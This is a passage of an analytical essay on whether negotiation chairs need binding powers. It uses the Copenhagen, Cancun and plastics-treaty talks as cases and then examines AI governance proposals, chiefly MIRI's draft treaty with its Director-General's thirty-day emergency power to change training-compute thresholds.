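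*The 'power of process'* argues that power and interests had hardly changed since Copenhagen, and that better management by the hosts and the UN explains much of the difference between the two conferences. That supports the claim that a skilled chair can do without binding discretion. But part of the improvement came from Espinosa's ruling. If the chair at Copenhagen had overruled objections as she did, that conference might also have counted as a success, though more governments were objecting there.

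Solón's warning proved right two years later. At the 2012 Doha climate conference, the Qatari chair gavelled through a set of decisions while Russia was trying to object. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine blocked the agenda of one of the permanent negotiating bodies for its entire two-week session in Bonn, because they wanted a discussion of how the conference makes decisions. Overruling Bolivia had done the talks little harm, but overruling Russia led to a procedural dispute in which delegations lost a session's work on other subjects.

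### The rejected drafts in the plastics talks

Governments began negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution in 2022 and gave themselves two years. Many wanted to limit plastic production and phase out harmful chemicals. Oil-producing states, which supply the raw material, wanted a treaty about waste. The governments still had not agreed when they met in Geneva in August 2025, with Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador as chair.

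On 13 August, with one day left on the schedule, Vayas issued a draft of his own that contained no limits on production. Governments that wanted such limits called it unacceptable, and oil-producing states said it still crossed their red lines. He issued another draft early on 15 August, after the talks had passed their deadline. Delegations did not accept that one either, and the session ended without an agreement.

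Like Dunkel, Vayas had put forward a compromise that neither side had written. The main difference was what a government would lose by refusing. A country that rejected Dunkel's package risked its place in the trading system and, as Otten recalls of the intellectual property talks, would have had to face American pressure alone. An oil producer that rejected Vayas's draft could go on selling plastic as before. Some on the other side also preferred no treaty to a weak one. In its statement *No Compromise on the Plastics Treaty*, the environmental think tank IISD called it reassuring that governments had not settled for a watered-down text.

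If one group prefers deadlock to a treaty without production limits, and the other prefers deadlock to a treaty with them, no chair can draft a text that both will accept. A vague clause might have worked, as it did for emissions trading at Kyoto, but only if both groups thought they could win the argument later.

Timing probably mattered too. Governments had two years to get used to Dunkel's draft while the largest traders bargained over the remaining points, but delegations had about two days, even with the overrun, to consider Vayas's drafts.

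Vayas resigned that October after widespread criticism of how he and his team had run the talks, as described in SEVENSEAS Media's *Global Plastics Treaty Negotiations Get a New Chair After Months of Deadlock* (2026). Julio Cordano of Chile succeeded him in February 2026. Heads of delegation have since met informally, most recently in Bangkok in September, where they discussed the next version of a paper that Cordano calls an "Aid to Negotiations", according to Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026). That title is much more modest than Dunkel's "Draft Final Act".

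Cordano thinks governments could reach a deal at their next formal session, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). The session will be held in Nairobi in March 2027, and in early December 2026 governments were still divided over production limits, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. If they agree while wanting much the same things as in 2025, Vayas's handling of the talks will look like a large part of the problem. Another failure would suggest no acceptable text exists.

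### A strong proposal, most of the time

A chair's draft is legally only a proposal. The United States stayed out of the Law of the Sea convention and the Kyoto Protocol, and the EC refused Dunkel's farm terms until it had negotiated better ones. Espinosa came closest to binding discretion, because she overruled Bolivia while it still objected. She could do this because the conference was adopting decisions that took effect without ratification. If it had been adopting a treaty, Bolivia could have declined to join.

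A mediator's formal power to decide may matter less than what happens to parties that refuse the result. The Cypriot parties had authorised Kofi Annan to complete their peace plan, but Greek Cypriots, who were joining the European Union either way, voted it down. Most of Dunkel's text became law in more than a hundred countries, although nobody had authorised him to arbitrate. By the end of the Uruguay Round, a government had to accept nearly all of the agreements together or stay out of the new World Trade Organization.

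These cases partly support the view that binding discretion is unnecessary. Chairs without it settled many secondary points, including some that had been deadlocked for years. But on seabed mining and plastics production, governments that could accept having no deal refused to accept the chair's text. An official with binding discretion could have ruled on those questions, though the same governments would have had even more reason to refuse to appoint one.

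The well-known successes are also a biased sample. Chairs write compromise drafts at many conferences, and people remember Dunkel's because it lasted. No one has counted how many such drafts fail, so these cases can show how a chair breaks a deadlock but not how often chairs succeed.

### Whether weak powers make a chair easy to choose

Dunkel, Estrada and Espinosa did not need a special election to act as they did. Dunkel already ran GATT, Estrada had led the preparatory talks, and Espinosa presided because Mexico was the host. Governments had accepted them for routine work before anyone knew which disputes they would settle. Accepting a chair in this way is much easier than agreeing on an arbitrator for a known dispute.

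Tallberg suggests another reason. Governments can choose a chair from a country with moderate or weak views on the subject, and can limit the chair's term or appoint a co-chair to keep watch. But he also notes that states struggle over who will chair conferences. This happened at the Law of the Sea conference in 1978, after Sri Lanka had dropped Amerasinghe from its delegation. Some governments argued that he could no longer preside, and the delegations had to vote to keep him.

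The plastics talks are the clearest evidence that weak formal powers are not enough. IISD's *INC-5.3* explained beforehand that there were candidates for chair from Chile, Pakistan and Senegal, and a strong preference for choosing one by acclamation. The choice came after three months of consultations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 7 February 2026* (2026). OceanCare's *INC5.3* (2026) recounts that it also took a seven-hour meeting and a vote, 123 days after Vayas had resigned.

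Still, the governments did elect a chair by vote. They needed consensus to adopt a treaty but not to choose who would chair the talks, so no single government could keep the post empty, as the United States had done by blocking the appointment of WTO judges. Voting seems to have mattered at least as much to filling the post as the chair's limited powers did.

Cordano has not promised to overrule objections. In written answers to Mongabay (2026), he backed adoption by consensus and declined to comment on other routes to an agreement. Governments might fight harder over a candidate who did promise to overrule objections. Cordano's position probably reassures the oil-producing states, but it also leaves them free to reject his text as they rejected his predecessor's.

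## Proposals for AI governance officials who could decide alone

The United Nations has two bodies for AI in general, and neither has a draft treaty that a chair could complete as Dunkel completed the trade agreement. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess existing research in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where every country can speak. Outside the UN, several governments run AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced models and cooperate through an international network. Neither the UN bodies nor the network can order a government or a company to do anything.

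Governments still argued about who would sit on the panel. AP (2026) reports that the UN selected the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by two of its agencies and its technology office. The United States objected to the panel itself and to "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen it, and asked for a recorded vote. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because, it said, the Russian nominee had close links to a state-owned bank.

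The Assembly voted on the whole list at once and no state had a veto, so neither objection kept anyone off the panel. The forty seats also left room for two American and two Chinese members.

In late November a UN committee approved a Russian resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the United States and the European Union objected, and TASS, the Russian news agency, reported that China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The text leaves out military uses of AI and calls for preventing a few companies and states from monopolising the technology. The full Assembly is due to vote on it in December.

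In Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres called for something stronger. He urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that this meant common baselines and evaluation methods for the most advanced systems. Oversight could mean anything from publishing reports to closing a data centre. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and governments have not agreed on a successor to take up the call.

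The two countries that lead in AI disagree about whether there should be global rules. At the Security Council in September, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews, a Russian technology site. That same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used the term "artificial intelligence" instead. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, noted that the two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel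 or what they would tell each other.

### Preparing authority before a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, published by the London think tank Chatham House, explains why the wider talks are stuck. It argues that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can regulate at home if it chooses. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' confidential weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Each government also hopes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give it an advantage no rival could match.

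If two governments racing to develop AI are both optimistic about winning, there may be no contract zone, meaning no deal that both prefer to racing. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each government thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of getting it. Each expects 60 from the race, and no division of 100 can give both that much, so a mediator with the power to decide could not help. If a serious accident then convinces both governments that the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves them with nothing, each expects only 30, and any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both than racing.

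Wilkinson and colleagues think only a crisis of this sort is likely to make rapid progress possible. They point to the financial crisis of 2008, after which governments created the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. They write that in a crisis, some officials can temporarily bypass the people who normally hold vetoes, if others accept the officials' authority as legitimate. They give Covid-19 as a counterexample, because governments disputed its origins, blamed one another and competed for vaccines, and the WHO had no means of enforcement.

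Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing that authority in advance. Governments should draft treaties now and keep them ready, as the United States did with a text on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Each country should also give its officials emergency powers over AI. These powers would take effect automatically when certain conditions were met, and would let officials demand data from companies and temporarily restrict what they do. Courts could review the officials' actions.

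These would be real powers to decide, but only within one country. An American official could shut down a data centre in Texas but not one in Shanghai. For crises that cross borders, Wilkinson and colleagues propose teams of experts from the national AI institutes, starting with those of allied countries, to diagnose the threat and help coordinate the response.

Someone also has to decide whether an automatic trigger has been met. Governments might all sign a text that activates emergency powers after a "loss of control" over an AI system, then argue about whether a particular accident qualifies. The draft treaties have a similar gap, because Wilkinson and colleagues would leave enforcement and limits on sovereignty to a later stage. That makes the drafts easier to agree on but postpones the question of who decides.

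Barbera and Jackson's work on voting rules offers some support for starting early, since members can agree on a rule more easily before they know who will lose under it. Governments don't yet know whose AI system will cause the first crisis, but they know which countries are ahead. The United States can already guess that a rule restricting the most advanced systems would affect American companies most.

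### A Director-General with thirty days

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, has gone much further and drafted a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the text article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist yet.

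The treaty would limit the computation that developers use to train an AI system, counted in basic arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict because developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

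An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus. Beneath it, a technical body would track chips, monitor training and decide which research to restrict. The Council would appoint the head of that body, the Director-General, for four years, renewable once. It could recall the Director-General, but neither government could do this alone. Each government could veto the technical body's decisions.

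The Director-General would normally propose changes to the technical rules and wait for the Council. But if waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training thresholds, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would last thirty days, after which it would need the Council's approval.

Scher and colleagues include this power because they do not trust their own numbers. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous system, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability.

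### How an emergency order would work

Suppose researchers publish a method that cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of 100. A run of 5 × 10²¹ operations, too small to need approval, could then produce a model that used to take 5 × 10²³. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored has the power of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, it would finish the run in about a week. MIRI estimated in 2025 that such a cluster cost roughly $500,000, so a well-funded university laboratory could own one.

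If the Director-General lowers the monitoring threshold from 10²² to 10²⁰ on the day the method appears, the rule stays as strict as it was. The United States and China would probably need more than a week to negotiate a new figure, and a laboratory could finish its run in that time.

Enforcing the order would take longer than issuing it, and thirty days might not be enough. Nobody is monitoring these small clusters, so the technical body would depend on laboratories to report what they were doing. The Director-General could also extend monitoring to clusters of fewer than 16 chips, but the authorities would have to find them through sales records, electricity use and tips from employees.

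The Council has to decide on the thirtieth day. If the United States refuses to approve the change because its companies want to use the new method, the threshold returns to 10²², whatever China and the other parties want. The United States only has to wait and does not have to offer anything in return.

A government might not have to wait thirty days to object to an emergency order. Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions but does not make clear whether the veto applies during that period. If it does not, the Director-General has binding discretion for a month. Otherwise, an emergency order lasts only until one of the two governments objects. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the technical body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", which suggests that a government could object at once.

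Article III also sets no limit on repeating an order. The Director-General might reissue the same threshold every thirty days, and no single government could dismiss the official for it. An immediate veto would prevent this but would remove the month of discretion. A real treaty would have to settle both points, because they determine whether the Director-General can decide anything against the wishes of a Council member.

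What happens after thirty days matters as much. The WTO's founders dealt with a similar problem by letting a ruling stand unless every member agreed to reject it. The table compares that rule with MIRI's two-member Council and with a fifteen-member council that votes by majority.

| Rule after thirty days | Who must agree to keep the change | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-member Council, by consensus | Both governments | Either government |
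| Fifteen-member council, by majority | Eight members, if all vote | Eight members, if all vote |
| WTO-style rule with two members | Nobody | Both governments together |

Under the WTO-style rule, the government that liked the new threshold could keep it in force for years. The Director-General would then be a true arbitrator between the two governments, and each would have far more reason to fight over who gets the job.

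The Director-General's emergency power adds less for larger training runs. An American and a Chinese inspector must both give written approval before any run above the monitoring threshold can start. Either government can therefore block such a run anywhere, including in the other's territory, and if they deadlock, the run does not take place. The technical body can also pause a run that produces worrying abilities until it considers it safe to continue, unless a Council member vetoes the order.

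### If the two governments cannot agree on a successor

Suppose the Director-General's second term is ending. The United States proposes an engineer who thinks the thresholds are already too strict, and China proposes one who wants to lower them. Each government rejects the other's candidate, and the Council cannot act without consensus.

Article III provides for no acting Director-General and no outside appointing authority. While the post was vacant, the bans would stay in force and inspectors would still have to approve the larger runs. But the thresholds would stay fixed, because only the Director-General can make emergency changes and the technical body proposes its ordinary changes through the Director-General. As training methods improved, the limits would in effect loosen without a vote. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could get nine times as much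 out of the same permitted computation after two years.

A vacancy would suit whichever government wanted looser limits, just as the empty Appellate Body suited governments that had lost trade cases. In this example, the United States wants looser limits, so it could block every candidate and blame China for proposing the wrong ones.

The drafters could let the outgoing Director-General stay until the Council chose a successor. The government that preferred the outgoing official would then have no reason to accept anyone else. If a deputy took over automatically, the governments would fight over who became deputy. An outside appointing authority, like the one that chose Roberts Owen for Brčko, would fill the post, but both governments would have to trust it when they signed the treaty.

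A council of two has one advantage in that it could use the shortlisting procedures designed for a union and an employer. The treaty could specify one of these procedures before anyone knew the candidates' names. That would prevent an accidental vacancy, but a government that wanted the post empty could still refuse to take part, or withhold its share of the technical body's budget, which the Council's members pay for.

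### Disputes between the Council's own members

The Council would also judge whether a party had broken the agreement. MIRI describes it as a possible "neutral arbitrator", which is plausible for a dispute between, say, India and France. But the United States and China are the governments most likely to accuse each other, and no third party would judge between them.

Suppose China suspects that an American laboratory is hiding a large training run. Under Article XI, the United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, China can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of the suspected site. The Council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States could block an inspection of its own laboratory, as well as a finding that it had violated the treaty.

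The draft is more careful about how inspectors are chosen. Both the accuser and the accused must approve them, which could easily cause delay, so the technical body keeps lists of people the parties have already accepted. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. The lists prevent disputes over who will inspect, but countries can still disagree about whether an inspection should happen.

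If the Council is deadlocked, the draft lets parties act on their own. The United States and China keep their own intelligence operations, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or an attack on the data centre. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the attacker could block a ruling against itself. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they attack, but a government has little reason to wait if its opponent can block that ruling.

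### A council that can outvote its members

MIRI has also drafted a version of the treaty in which no single government can block the council. The council's fifteen members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, without their veto, and ten others elected by all the parties to the treaty. The Director-General has the same thirty-day power. If the council cannot agree within 24 hours on whether to keep a change, it decides by a majority vote of those present. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough.

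Appointing or recalling the Director-General takes a two-thirds vote, or ten votes if everyone takes part. If the council split in the same proportions as the UN committee did over the Russian resolution in November, the larger side would have about nine seats and the smaller about six. The larger side could keep an emergency threshold in force and order an inspection, but it would need at least one vote from the other side to appoint a Director-General. The post could still be left vacant if six governments blocked an appointment.

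The problem is that the United States and China could both be outvoted. Thirteen governments could order an inspection of an American laboratory over American objections. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting this when it would not accept a scientific panel that only writes reports. Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council by arguing that power over the agreement should reflect who leads in AI, and that fewer members can change the rules faster. Two members can act faster than fifteen when they agree, but a disagreement between them would block any decision.

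### Which proposals give someone the power to decide

| Body or official | What it could do | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess research | Nobody needs to |
| US–China incident channel | Carry messages | Either government, by not using it |
| National crisis officials (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Restrict AI companies in their own country | That country's courts |
| Teams from allied AI institutes (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Diagnose a threat and help coordinate a response | Each participating government |
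| Director-General, ordinary changes (MIRI's two-member Council) | Propose new technical rules | Either the United States or China |
| Director-General, emergency changes (MIRI's two-member Council) | Bind every party for up to thirty days | Either of the two after thirty days, perhaps sooner |
| Director-General, emergency changes (MIRI's fifteen-member council) | Bind every party for thirty days, or longer with the council's approval | A majority of the council |

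Some proposals would have governments build advanced AI together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023, and Wilkinson and colleagues mention calls for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The head of such a project would have to decide what to train next and when a system was too dangerous to keep developing, so governments might fight harder over that post than over an inspector's. Scher and colleagues prefer a halt because they think no one, including an international body, yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.

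### Speed and technical change

The main argument for letting one official decide is speed. In the example of the new training method, the danger arose within a week, but treaties change much more slowly. Governments have not amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since it came into force in 1970, and instead adapt it through conferences held every five years. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better because it allows technical changes through an easier procedure than full amendment.

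Governments could do without an official by writing a formula into the treaty, as with the river gauge, so that the thresholds fell automatically as training became more efficient. But efficiency is harder to measure than the water in a river, because the technical body would have to test new models, compare them with old ones and judge which abilities count. A formula about training runs would also not cover a new kind of AI that needed few chips, whereas an official could respond to it.

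The official could still be wrong, and the emergency power covers "changes" to the thresholds, which includes raising them. Lowering a threshold by mistake might halt a hospital's research for a month, which is harmful but reversible, while raising one could have permanent effects because a model trained under the order would still exist after it lapsed. About 8,000 H100 chips running at half speed could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in thirty days. To justify raising a threshold, a Director-General would have to claim that keeping the old limit was itself a security risk, for instance because a country needed a stronger model to defend itself against a cyberattack. The drafters could remove this danger by allowing emergency orders to lower thresholds but not raise them.

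Under Article XIII, the Director-General could also let the technical body publish detailed test results by deciding that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The Council can let a threshold lapse, but nobody could undo the publication.

### Sovereignty, capture and concentrated power

Lauren Lovelace, an official at the American mission to the UN, raised the sovereignty objection when the Assembly voted on the scientific panel. AP reports her saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" if authoritarian regimes might influence them. MIRI's draft answers part of this objection by giving the United States a veto over the technical body. But it gives China the same veto, and it requires a Chinese inspector's approval before an American company can begin a large training run. An American government that shares Lovelace's view may object more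 to these Chinese powers than to a powerful Director-General.

China's objection is about secrets. Under the draft, developers must show the technical body all their training code and data before a monitored run. Inspectors may not take storage devices away, but the body can ask for copies of the model during training and at the end. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right that China cannot let third parties see its models' weights, the talks could fail over this clause before they reach the choice of Director-General.

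Capture is a danger because two governments would choose the Director-General, fund the technical body and decide on a second term. A Director-General who wanted that second term would avoid orders that either government resented, much as the arbitrators in Klement and Neeman's model protected their records. A single, longer term would help. The Director-General could also exempt projects considered safe from the training limits, subject to a Council member's veto. If the United States and China both wanted exemptions for their own laboratories, no other country would have a vote.

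Other countries would have little say over anything. The Council can amend the treaty by its own consensus, so two governments could change the obligations of every other party. A country that disliked the change could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. It would also remain exposed to attack if others believed it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think this risk is smaller than the risk on the present course.

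Critics of a single decider might therefore have more reason to worry about the Council than about the Director-General. The Director-General acts alone for at most a month, and only on a short list of technical questions, while the Council has no time limit and nobody above it. A court, or a majority of the other parties, could review the Council's amendments and exemptions without slowing an emergency order. Wilkinson and colleagues ask for similar limits on the national officials they propose, who would have to answer to judges and publish what they did.

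### Choosing an AI system instead of a person

If governments let an AI system set the thresholds to avoid the fight over a Director-General, they would have to agree on whose model to use, what instructions to give it and who could update it. A model has no nationality and no second term to seek, but the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and each of those two governments would suspect a model from the other country.

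A model could be harder to agree on than a person. Both governments could test a model on a thousand invented cases and compare the results, which they couldn't do with a human candidate. A government that learned which cases the model would decide against it would have a specific reason to reject the model. The tests still might not predict what the model would do in a real emergency because, as Scher and colleagues point out, no one can be certain how an AI system would act in situations unlike those in its training.

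### Who would settle the terms of the treaty

All these officials would get their powers from an agreement that governments have yet to negotiate. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the United States and China lead those negotiations themselves, after several years of smaller steps. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on resembles one of the early steps. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that countries such as Singapore, Switzerland and Qatar could offer neutral places to meet, which is ordinary mediation without binding discretion.

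A training threshold is a number, which makes it better suited to final-offer arbitration than most treaty clauses. Suppose the United States offered 10²⁵ operations, China offered 10²³, and the arbitrator thought that 3 × 10²⁴ was right. The arbitrator's figure is closer to the Chinese offer by subtraction but closer to the American offer by ratio, since the American offer is about three times that figure and the Chinese offer is one-thirtieth of it. The two governments would have to agree on how to measure closeness before they made their offers, and each could work out in advance which method favoured it.
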